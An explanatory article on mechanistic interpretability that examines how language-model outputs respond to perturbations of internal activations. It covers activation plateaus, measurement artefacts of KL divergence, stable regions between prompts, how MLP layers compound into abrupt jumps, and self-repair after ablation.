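# How a neural network's output changes with the size of a perturbation to its activations

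## What does it mean to perturb an activation and measure the response?

A neural network computes its output through a sequence of layers, and the intermediate results passed between layers are vectors of numbers called activations. Researchers can perturb, or change, one of these vectors and run the remaining layers on the changed version. The difference between the new output and the original output is the network's response to the perturbation. If they repeat this with larger changes along the same direction, they get a response curve, which plots the change in output against the size of the perturbation.

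The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that examines a trained network's internals to try to explain how it computes its outputs. In language models, the change in the output is often far from proportional to the size of the perturbation, so doubling the perturbation does not simply double the change. Many response curves stay nearly flat over a range of sizes, rise abruptly and then level off.

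### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first converts each token into a vector. In each layer, an attention step then moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector at a position rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the next-token probabilities. A single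 run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass.

An activation here is the vector that a network computes at one layer and one token position while processing a particular input. A residual-stream activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and can have tens of thousands in large models. A perturbation experiment changes an activation while keeping the learned weights and the prompt fixed, so any change in the output must come from the perturbation.

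Researchers insert the altered vector by activation patching. In the usual form, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the replacement comes from a run on a different prompt. For example, an experimenter might save activations from "The Louvre is in", insert them into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and measure the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". A perturbation study inserts the replacement in the same way, but the replacement is the original activation plus a controlled change. The original is usually a natural activation, one that the network produces on real text. For comparison, researchers also start from synthetic activations, such as random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural ones.

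Because layers only add to the residual stream, a perturbation stays in the sum unless a later layer writes a vector that cancels it. If later layers did not react to the perturbation, the final activation would shift by exactly the vector the experimenter added. But they do react, and because their reaction is nonlinear, the response curve can depart from a straight line. The attention weights and the MLP's activation function are nonlinear, and so is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size before each step uses it.

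Researchers choose which direction to perturb based on ideas about how networks represent information. A common hypothesis is that features, meaning properties of the input such as its language or sentiment, correspond to directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others. According to *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), the evidence for superposition in large language models is still only indirect and comes mainly from the success of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that learns to rewrite activations as sums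 of a few directions from a large dictionary.

Steering uses the same operation to change a model's behaviour, by adding a chosen direction to its activations. In one experiment, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) added a "wedding" vector to the residual stream of GPT-2 XL before layer 6, which made the model's completions more about weddings. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that the amount of the vector to add is still largely chosen by rules of thumb.

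### Two ways to vary the size

The additive perturbation replaces an activation x with

x + αd,

where d is a vector of length one and α is the distance moved. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, use this form and increase α from 0 to 101. The formula is simple, but it changes two things at once. As Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, point out, adding a vector alters both the direction of the activation and its norm (its length). If d is at right angles to x, the norm grows from |x| to √(|x|² + α²).

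The norm-matched perturbation keeps the length constant and rotates the activation by an angle θ:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · |a| · d⊥.

Here a is the original activation and d⊥ is a unit vector orthogonal to it. We get d⊥ from an arbitrary direction d by subtracting the part of d that lies along a and rescaling the remainder to length one. The two terms are at right angles, and cos² θ + sin² θ = 1, so the result has the same norm as a for every θ. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use this form by default because it separates the effects of direction from those of magnitude.

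An angle converts into a distance without much trouble. Rotation changes the activation by (cos θ − 1)|a| along its old direction and by sin θ · |a| across it, and by Pythagoras the total distance is 2 sin(θ/2) · |a|. A rotation of 40° therefore moves the vector 0.68 of its norm. Reaching the same angle by adding an orthogonal vector takes a larger step and leaves a longer activation:

| Angle | Distance moved by rotation (fraction of norm) | Orthogonal addition needed for the same angle (fraction of norm) | Norm after that addition (original = 1) |
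|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.02 |
| 40° | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.31 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 90° | 1.41 | out of reach | – |
| 180° | 2.00 | out of reach | – |

The two methods nearly coincide for small angles but differ for large ones, and whether the difference matters depends on the norm's role in the model. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this on seven language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts such as sentiment or toxicity from activations. Classifiers that saw only the direction did about as well as those that saw the whole vector, while classifiers that saw only the norm performed near chance. The norm did affect text quality, however. Under strong steering, allowing a modest increase in the norm lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of up to 1.8 compared with holding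 it fixed, with little change in the steering effect. Fixing the norm therefore makes the experiment cleaner, but at large angles it can itself reduce text quality.

### Why a size needs a scale

Whether a perturbation of length 10 is large depends on how far apart activations typically are. In GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim measured a mean distance of about 82 between two natural activations at layer 6. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reports a typical distance of only about 50 near the start of the same network. A perturbation of length 10 therefore covers about an eighth of the typical distance at layer 6 and a fifth at the earlier layer.

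The symbol α means different things in different papers. Heimersheim and Mendel first scale the direction to the norm of the original activation, so their α = 0.5 moves the activation by half that norm. If the direction had unit length instead, α = 0.5 at layer 6 would move the activation by less than one per cent of the distance between two natural activations.

Steering studies often scale a vector of arbitrary length, so the multiplier alone is a poor measure of the perturbation's size. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that a multiplier of 3 was tolerable for a vector of norm 10.58 but caused a collapse for one of norm 28.54. The perturbations therefore had norms of about 32 and 86. The paper attributes the difference in outcome to direction as well as magnitude. That may well be right, but this comparison can't show whether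 direction mattered, because the norms also differ by a factor of 2.7.

Dividing a perturbation's size by the activation's own norm makes it easier to compare across settings, though this works less well in some models than in others. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms were fairly uniform at the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but much more variable in Gemma, where a fixed α is a mild perturbation for one input and a severe one for another.

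### Measuring the change in output

The vertical axis of a response curve also needs a definition, and three measures are common.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the complete next-token distributions before and after the perturbation. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) its probability afterwards, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)),

summed over the vocabulary. The value is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. With just two possible tokens, a change from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a divergence of 0.23 (using natural logarithms).

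KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when there is no perturbation, so a smooth KL curve always starts with a slope of zero, even if the logits move in exact proportion to the perturbation. For example, if two tokens start out equally likely, shifting the difference between their logits by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.00125, and shifting it by 1 gives 0.12, nearly a hundred times as much for a tenfold shift. A flat start on a KL plot is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual, unless a comparison curve (from synthetic activations, say) rises sooner.

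The L2 distance at a later layer avoids this. It is the straight-line distance between the activations in the perturbed and unperturbed runs, and in a linear network it would grow in proportion to α from the start. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturb layer 2 and measure at the second-to-last layer, so that as many layers as possible lie in between. The L2 distance also shows whether later layers bring different activations closer together. A basin is a region of activation space whose points end up close together because of this. However, the L2 distance counts every change in the vector equally, including changes that don't affect the next token.

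Logit difference is a narrower measure that subtracts the logit of one candidate token from that of another, such as the wrong name from the right name at the end of a sentence. Exponentiating it gives the ratio of the two probabilities, so an average difference of 3.5 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) means that the model favours the correct name by about 33 to 1. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, because contributions to the residual stream add up in it almost linearly. However, a perturbation that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit, which raises the difference as if the model had improved.

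Measuring the response in plain probabilities is riskier. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. Suppose a model has two possible answers and a perturbation raises the logit difference in equal steps from −6 to 6. The response curve is a straight line in logits, but softmax alone makes the probability of the favoured answer appear to stay flat, change abruptly and then level off (0.2%, 1.8%, 12%, 50%, 88%, 98%, 99.8%).

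Averaging can distort a curve in the opposite direction. Suppose the responses of ten inputs each jump from 0 to 1, the first at size 1, the second at size 2, and so on up to 10. Their mean climbs steadily, without the jump that each input shows. Lee and Heimersheim, who average over about two million tokens, list their reliance on the mean as a limitation.

### Three curves and their slopes at zero

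Three invented curves illustrate much of the vocabulary for response curves. In the first, y = α, the response y is proportional to the perturbation size α. The second, y = max(0, α − 3), has a threshold, so the response stays at zero until α exceeds 3. The third, y = α/(1 + α), saturates, so the response starts rising as soon as α exceeds 0 but never reaches 1.

| | Proportional | Thresholded | Saturating |
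|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at α = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Response at α = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Response at α = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Response at α = 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Size at which the response reaches 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Size at which the response reaches 1 | 1 | 4 | never |

All three shapes are idealised, but real responses can come close to the first. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along directions for care, fairness and sanctity, and straight lines accounted for more than 97% of the variance in the responses over the range tested.

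The flat part of the second curve is an activation plateau, a range of perturbation sizes around an activation over which the output changes far less than it does at larger sizes. The flattening of the third curve is saturation. To compare directions, researchers usually choose a threshold for the response and record the perturbation size at which the curve crosses it, called the plateau edge. A direction is sensitive if its edge is at a smaller size than that of a stated baseline direction. The last two rows of the table show that the choice of threshold can determine whether a curve has an edge. At a threshold of 0.5, every curve has one, including the proportional curve, which has no plateau. At a threshold of 1, the saturating curve has none. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that with a single threshold for all directions, the least responsive directions never reached it and the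 most responsive crossed it at very small angles, so they set a separate threshold for each pair of directions they compared.

Gradient methods compute the slope at zero. For a real network, the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to an activation, gives the response to an infinitesimal step in any direction. Attribution patching multiplies such a derivative by the size of an intended change to estimate the effect of activation patching without running the patched network. At α = 5, this calculation correctly predicts a response of 5 for the proportional curve. It predicts 0 for the thresholded curve, where the true response is 2, and 5 for the saturating curve, where the true response is 0.83. The proportional and saturating curves have the same slope at zero, so no calculation from that slope alone could distinguish them.

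A finite difference divides the change in output by a nonzero step, and it helps only if the step is long enough. With a step of 0.1, the three estimates are 1, 0 and 0.91, close to the slopes at zero. With a step of 5, they are 1, 0.4 and 0.17. The 0.4 is an average over the thresholded curve's flat stretch and its rise, and the curve doesn't have that slope at any point.

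## Does a small perturbation change the output at all?

A small perturbation usually changes the output, but often by very little. When researchers move an activation away from its value on real text, the output of most language models tested changes slowly at first and much faster further out. Much of the evidence for these regions of slow change, called activation plateaus, comes from experiments in 2024. Those experiments also uncovered a measurement problem that can make a plateau appear where there is none.

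### Natural and random starting points

In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel compared perturbations of natural and random activations in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on ten-token snippets of web text and changed the residual stream at the last token, between the first and second of its twelve layers ("before layer 1" in their numbering, which starts from zero). They drew the random activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. The two groups therefore have the same average squared norm and the same spread along every direction, but the random activations were not computed from text.

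They moved in random directions from both natural and random activations and measured the KL divergence of the next-token predictions. When they rotated a natural activation at constant norm, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, whereas it rose immediately when they rotated a random activation. They found the same contrast when they added a vector instead of rotating. They also mapped the KL divergence over a plane through three natural activations and found a plateau around each one.

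A 40° rotation moves an activation a long way. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical norm at this point in the network at about 56, so the rotation covers a distance of about 38. Two unrelated activations there are typically only 40 to 50 apart. On this measure, the model's predictions hardly change under a perturbation almost as large as the distance between activations from different texts.

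Heimersheim and Mendel cautioned that the result might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on inputs unlike its training data. The comparison shows that the two kinds of activation differ, but not which of them needs explaining. In the comments on their post, one reader argued that any model that predicts well should have plateaus around natural activations, because similar texts produce similar activations and mostly call for similar predictions. Training puts no such constraint on vectors that no text produces. Heimersheim replied that this was a good reason to expect plateaus, but that it didn't explain how the network becomes insensitive to small perturbations.

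### Why KL divergence looks flat near zero

A KL curve starts flat even when the logits change in proportion to the perturbation, and the formula shows how flat. Let δ(t) be the amount by which a perturbation changes the logit of token t. Softmax then makes the new probability Q(t) proportional to P(t) · exp(δ(t)), and substituting this into the definition gives

KL(P‖Q) = log Σ P(t) · exp(δ(t)) − Σ P(t) · δ(t).

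For small changes, the terms proportional to δ cancel, and the largest term left is

KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ Var(δ),

where Var(δ) is the variance of the logit changes, weighting each token by its original probability. In a linear network, doubling the perturbation doubles every δ(t), so it quadruples the KL divergence.

With two equally likely tokens, a shift of s in the difference between their logits gives a KL divergence of log cosh(s/2), which is close to s²/8 when s is small:

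| Shift in logit difference | KL divergence | KL divergence per unit of shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 3.31 | 0.41 |

The last column climbs towards 0.5 instead of staying constant, so KL divergence is not proportional to the shift. The KL curve looks flat at first and then rises steadily, so someone who saw only that curve might well call the flat part a plateau.

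Giglemiani and colleagues encountered this in GPT-2 small itself. They perturbed the final activation, just before the model converts it into logits, where no later layers could produce a plateau. The KL curve still looked like a step, so they concluded that the step shape might be an artefact of KL divergence or of softmax.

Comparing natural with random starting points removes much of the problem, because the same formula applies to both curves. Some of it remains because the variance in the formula depends on the original probabilities. If the two tokens start at probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 rather than 0.5 each, the KL divergence for a small shift s is about 0.005s² instead of 0.125s², or 25 times smaller. So if natural activations lead to more confident predictions than random ones, their KL curves could start flatter even if the layers respond to both in the same way.

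Two further checks make that explanation unlikely for GPT-2 small. In the same comment thread, Heimersheim reported that the difference between natural and random activations disappeared in a test that perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second. The difference should have remained if the conversion to probabilities caused it. Heimersheim and Mendel also found the difference when they measured the L2 distance between late-layer activations, which doesn't involve probabilities.

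### How flat is a plateau?

Giglemiani and colleagues worked mainly with the L2 distance after the last layer, because KL plots tend to obscure the shape of a plateau. They used the same model, layer and prompt length as the earlier experiment and moved each activation in 100 steps of length 0.5. The curves rose from the start in a roughly straight line, with a slope that varied between perturbations, and then bent upwards.

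As natural activations moved towards random ones, the slope took 30 steps on average to change by more than 10% from its initial value. That is a distance of 15, or about a quarter of the typical norm. The steepest part of the curve came at around step 52, a distance of 26. On the KL curves for the same kind of perturbation, it came later, at around step 59. The paper suggests that the model's predictions may be more robust to noise than its final activations, but a curve that grows with the square of a small change would also tend to steepen later.

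An activation plateau is thus a stretch of low slope where small perturbations still have an effect. This is expected for any smooth network. If J is the Jacobian and d is the direction of the perturbation, a small step of size α changes the later activation by about α|Jd|. The L2 curve therefore starts with slope |Jd|, which is zero only if J maps d to zero.

A response curve starts with a plateau only if its initial slope is low compared with the slope further along the same curve or the slope around a different starting point. A straight initial section is not enough to identify a plateau, because a steep response can be straight too.

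### Plateaus around activations built from SAE directions

Natural and random activations may differ because a vector has a plateau around it as long as it is a sum of a few feature directions, each at a realistic strength. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this "bag of SAE latents" hypothesis (latents are the directions in an SAE's dictionary) by building synthetic activations from the latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small.

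When this SAE accurately reconstructs a natural activation, it uses about 21 directions on average. The strongest accounts for about half of the total strength and the second strongest for about a tenth. In the simpler of two constructions, the experimenters replaced each active direction with another that is active about equally often, and kept the original strengths. The other construction also preserved some of the geometry. They chose a new strongest direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.42 to the old one, the average they had measured between natural activations. They picked the remaining directions so that their angles to the new strongest direction matched those in the original activation.

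They moved natural, random and both kinds of assembled activation towards random targets, 1,000 times each, and recorded the step at which the L2 distance passed 20. A later step means a flatter start:

| Starting point | Flatness of the plateau |
|---|---|
| Natural activation | Flattest |
| SAE directions with matched frequencies, strengths and angles | About the same as random |
| Random activation with matched mean and covariance | About the same as the structured construction |
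| SAE directions with matched frequencies and strengths | Steepest |

The structured activations therefore did no better than random vectors, and the simple ones did worse. The weakness must lie mostly in how the experimenters chose the directions, because the SAE can express vectors that have plateaus. When they encoded a natural activation with the SAE and decoded it, the reconstruction still had a plateau. They didn't account for which directions tend to occur together in real text, for example, and they suggest trying this next.

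This is evidence against the simple version of the hypothesis, but only from one layer of one small model. Heimersheim and Mendel also made a milder prediction: they expected plateaus to persist if one adds or removes a couple of SAE features. This result doesn't test that prediction, because the assembled activations replaced every active direction, a far larger change.

### Stable regions between two prompts

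A perturbation can also move one natural activation toward another. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested this in two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion parameters) and three Qwen2 models (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion). They took the activations A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer at the last token. Then they ran the model on the first prompt, replacing A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each value, they measured the L2 distance between the resulting final-layer activation and the original one, and divided it by the distance at α = 1, so every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

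One experiment with Qwen2-0.5B compared the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" with the same prompt ending in "in" instead of "very". The output stayed near that of the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed near that of the second. The logit difference between the top two predictions, "quiet" and "a", followed a similar curve, so the jump also affected what the model would write next. When the two prompts differed only in ending with "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight.

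Janiak and colleagues infer that the residual stream divides into stable regions, and that the output changes little within a region but sharply at its boundaries. In their interpretation, the first pair of prompts lies in different regions and the second pair in the same region. The inference about the second pair is weaker, because dividing by the distance at α = 1 hides how much the output changed overall. A line is straight if the output barely changes, as it would inside a region, but also if it changes a lot at a steady rate. Untrained networks also gave nearly straight lines, which the paper takes as a sign that they have no regions. The undivided distances would help to tell these cases apart.

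#### Training and model size

To see how general the jumps are, Janiak and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English-language books and repeated the experiment at several points in training and on each model size. They measured the sharpness of each curve by its steepest slope and took the median over all pairs, which avoids the blurring that comes from averaging the curves. The curves grew sharper as training progressed, and this levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. In both model families, the curves were also sharper in larger models.

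Sharper curves could mean that a model has more regions or that the boundaries between them are narrower. The paper examines both possibilities by plotting two-dimensional slices through three natural activations in OLMo-7B. Each point is coloured by how closely its output resembles the output of each of the three activations. Before training, the colours blend smoothly. During training, patches of solid colour form and their edges become narrower. Existing regions also appear to split in a few slices, but this is a visual impression and isn't based on a count of regions.

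Most of these results concern perturbations right after the first layer. In Qwen2-1.5B, the experimenters also perturbed the activation after the seventh layer. The curves were smoother there but still jumped near the middle.

#### Comparison with the linear pieces of a network

Stable regions might simply be the polytopes, or flat-sided regions, into which many networks divide their input space. This division occurs when a network's neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Within one polytope, the same neurons are active everywhere, so the network computes a single linear function. Qwen2's MLPs use a smooth activation function, so they fit this description only approximately, but we can still roughly count the boundaries from the sign of each neuron's gate (the value that determines how much of the neuron's signal passes).

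Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had a different sign at the two ends of a path. Typically hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates did, although the response curve appeared to show the path crossing only one boundary between stable regions. The true number of sign changes must be higher, since the count covers only one of 24 layers and misses any gate that changes sign and then changes back. The paper concludes that stable regions are much larger than polytopes.

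That is plausible, but the count compares only the two ends of the path, so it doesn't show where along the path the gates change sign. If most of them change sign near the jump, the flat stretches on either side contain fewer pieces than the total suggests. The paper describes its evidence about region size as indirect.

#### What prompts in one region have in common

The larger test by Janiak and colleagues supports the claim that prompts in the same region end in the same token, which is narrower than their claim that such prompts are similar in meaning. They sorted pairs of prompts by the steepest slope of their curves in Qwen2-0.5B, where a straight line has a slope of 1. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while pairs above 10 ended in different tokens. One low-slope pair was "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", which both end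 in "the" but otherwise have little in common.

This makes sense because the experimenters intervened after a single layer, when the model has had only one attention step to mix earlier words into the last position. The activation there probably still depends mostly on the last token. The rest of the network then processes the swapped activation in the context of the first prompt.

The better evidence that meaning plays a role comes from three hand-picked pairs of prompts with different but related endings, such as "breathtaking" and "spectacular". All three gave nearly straight curves. But there were only three pairs, and the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. The paper suggests that more capable models make more precise predictions even for nearly identical prompts.

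### Which findings hold in newer models

The jump between two prompts is among the better replicated of these findings. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, found it again in GPT-2 Large using L2 distances, although some pairs of prompts gave fairly straight curves there too.

The evidence for Gemma is mixed. Janiak and colleagues mention similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but call Gemma a notable exception, without saying which version they tried. In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, using L2 distances. They also measured plateau edges in five other models, including Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. However, they place the edge where the response reaches half the maximum response of the less responsive of two directions. A response that grows in proportion to the perturbation can also reach this threshold,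 so the edges alone don't show that the response in those five models starts out flat.

The difference between natural and random starting points is more complicated than it looked in GPT-2 small. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found regions of weak response around natural activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. But synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance also lay in such regions, and rotating either kind changed a single layer's output in much the same way. They found a clear difference when they followed a path between two activations through several layers. Natural activations were separated from each other by a zone of strong response, while synthetic ones generally lay in the same region of weak response.

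## Why does the output stay flat and then change abruptly?

The jump between two prompts builds up gradually as an activation passes through the layers, and most of it seems to come from the MLPs. This is the main finding of Shinkle and Heimersheim's 2025 experiments on the 36-layer GPT-2 Large. Other researchers have found that later layers counteract disturbances, which could also flatten a response curve, though there is less evidence that this causes plateaus.

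### Following the jump through the layers

Shinkle and Heimersheim ran GPT-2 on pairs of prompts that differ only in their last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". Each activation in GPT-2 depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the activations in the two runs differ only at the last position. Like Janiak and colleagues, they moved in small steps between the two activations at that position in an early layer.

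They rotated the first activation towards the second while steadily adjusting its length. A straight line between the two would have passed through unusually short vectors. For example, the midpoint between two perpendicular activations of equal length is only 0.71 times as long as either one.

To see which prompt each result resembled, they computed a relative distance,

d = |x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|),

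where x is the result of an intermediate step at some later point in the network, and A and B are the results for the two prompts. The value is 0 at the first prompt and 1 at the second. The curved path does not itself create a plateau in d. If the later layers left the vectors alone, a step a quarter of the way between two perpendicular activations of equal length would give d = 0.26, close to a straight line.

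However, d doesn't show whether points move closer to A. Suppose x stays one unit from A, on the line to B, while the layers increase the distance between A and B from 10 to 100. Then d falls from 0.1 to 0.01, although x is no closer to A.

Shinkle and Heimersheim measured d after each successive layer and found that the flat stretches became flatter and the jump sharper. The jump in the final output was also sharper when they inserted the intermediate vectors at earlier layers. They then fixed the number of layers between insertion and measurement and moved this window along the network. A longer window gave a sharper jump, and early layers sharpened it more than late ones. Flat stretches still formed when the window was late in the network, so the jump can't come from one particular layer.

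The experiments focus on pairs of prompts that have plateaus, so they explain how a jump develops much better than why other pairs give fairly straight curves.

### How a weak effect compounds

A numerical example shows how many weak effects can add up to an abrupt change. Let a single number t describe where an activation lies between two prompts, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and suppose that every layer replaces t with

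g(t) = t²(3 − 2t).

This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and moves every other value towards the nearer end. Applying it five times gives:

| Layers passed | Start at 0.2 | Start at 0.4 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.6 | Slope at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 2.3 |
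| 3 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| 5 | below 0.00001 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 7.6 |

Two activations that start close together, at 0.4 and 0.6, end up near opposite ends of the range after five layers. The last column follows from the chain rule, which gives the slope of a composed function as the product of the slopes at each stage. The slope of g is 6t(1 − t), which is 1.5 at the midpoint. Since g maps the midpoint to itself, the slope there after five layers is 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6.

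The same multiplication flattens the ends of the curve. At t = 0.2, a single layer has a slope of 0.96, so its response looks almost proportional. But each layer moves the value closer to 0, where g is flatter, so the combined slope of five layers is less than a millionth.

This is an illustration, not a model fitted to GPT-2. It replaces a vector of 1,280 numbers with a single number, and it assumes, without explaining why, that each layer has an S-shaped response. It also puts the steep part of every layer's response in the same place. If the steep parts were scattered along the path, their slopes wouldn't multiply at a single point and the jump would be less sharp.

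### MLPs or attention?

Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one part of each layer at a time to find out which part produces the plateaus. They first set every attention output to its average over all the interpolation steps, so that only the MLP outputs could vary. The curves remained much the same. When they froze the MLP outputs in the same way and let the attention outputs vary, the plateaus disappeared. They concluded that variation in the MLP outputs is necessary for plateaus and largely sufficient.

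The result is clear for this set-up, but the set-up limits what attention can do. Because only the last position changes, attention can change only how much it draws on each earlier token and what the last token itself contributes. If an experimenter altered a token in the middle of a prompt, attention would have to carry every effect on later positions, so it might matter more.

Attention could in principle produce plateaus as well, because softmax turns its scores into weights. When a head divides its weight between two tokens and the first token's score rises relative to the second's, the first token's weight stays nearly flat, rises steeply and then flattens again, just as the probability of one of two answers does when its logit rises. The same small change in the scores shifts the weight 14 times as much when the scores are equal as when they differ by 4. The head's output is a weighted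 average of one vector from each token, so it follows the same curve. In a comment on the post, Shinkle noted a second source of nonlinearity. A token's score for itself is the product of two quantities that both depend on its activation, so the score changes nonlinearly even when the activation moves steadily.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) provides some independent evidence about MLPs from newer models. It measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which activations spread, before and after each part of a layer in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the layer where the models compress their activations most, attention raised the effective rank by about 5% on average and the MLP lowered it by about 7%. The increase and decrease occurred in both models on all three datasets. This is consistent with MLPs doing the compressing, but effective rank measures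 the overall spread of activations, and the paper didn't track altered copies of one activation as they approached each other.

#### Is layer normalisation needed?

An MLP block in GPT-2 begins with layer normalisation, which is nonlinear. Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to use a linear operation instead of layer normalisation. The response curves were almost identical, though perhaps slightly less sharp.

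So a network can have plateaus without layer normalisation, though layer normalisation may still contribute to them in networks that have it. In the ordinary model, the activation gets shorter near the jump, which makes normalisation more sensitive there because the same step turns a shorter vector further. A sideways step of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by 5.7° and a vector of length 5 by 11.3°. The altered model also learned most of its weights while it still used layer normalisation, and Shinkle and Heimersheim note that a model trained without it from the start might work differently.

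### Where the MLPs are most sensitive

If compounding explains the jump, individual MLPs should be more sensitive at the jump than on the plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim computed each MLP's Jacobian at every step and measured its size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm peaked where the output changed fastest.

The peaks were narrower in deeper layers, but those layers don't necessarily have sharper boundaries. In the numerical example, 80% of evenly spaced starting points lie between 0.1 and 0.9 before the first layer, and only about 13% do after the fifth. A deep layer therefore receives few vectors from the middle of the path, so its region of high sensitivity takes up few steps on the plot.

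Shinkle and Heimersheim acknowledge that the Frobenius norm has the drawback of combining sensitivity in all directions, including ones in which the activation never moves. The length |Jd|, where d is a unit vector in the step direction, would measure the sensitivity that matters for the curve.

They also counted how many MLP neurons changed sign at each step and divided by the distance the MLP's input had moved. Janiak and colleagues had counted sign changes only between the two ends of a path, which left open whether the changes cluster at the jump. In GPT-2 Large they do to some extent, since the number of sign changes per unit distance rose moderately at the jump and nowhere else. It did not rise this way for a pair of prompts without a jump.

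These measurements show where the output changes abruptly, but not why training leads to this. One proposal is that networks must correct small errors if they store features in superposition, but the shape of a single response curve isn't enough to tell whether that is true.

### Later layers also counteract disturbances

A response curve could also start flat because later parts of the network compensate for the change. Researchers first studied this effect, called self-repair, in experiments that ablate (knock out) a component, for example by replacing its output with its output from another prompt.

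#### Self-repair after ablation

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the logit of the predicted token, with all later layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the later layers can change in response to the ablation. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

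In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the predicted token after the experimenters ablated attention layer 18. Late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the predicted token, lowered it less. These reactions were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier work had suggested dropout as the cause because it switches off random parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as a general explanation because their model was trained without it.

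The reduced opposition from late MLPs can occur without a backup system. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Some attention heads react similarly. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when three heads that help GPT-2 small complete a sentence with the right name are removed, two later heads that normally lower that name's logit account for 39% of the repair.

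Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they ablated single attention heads on general text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, there was almost no repair on some tokens, while on others it more than made up for the loss caused by the ablation.

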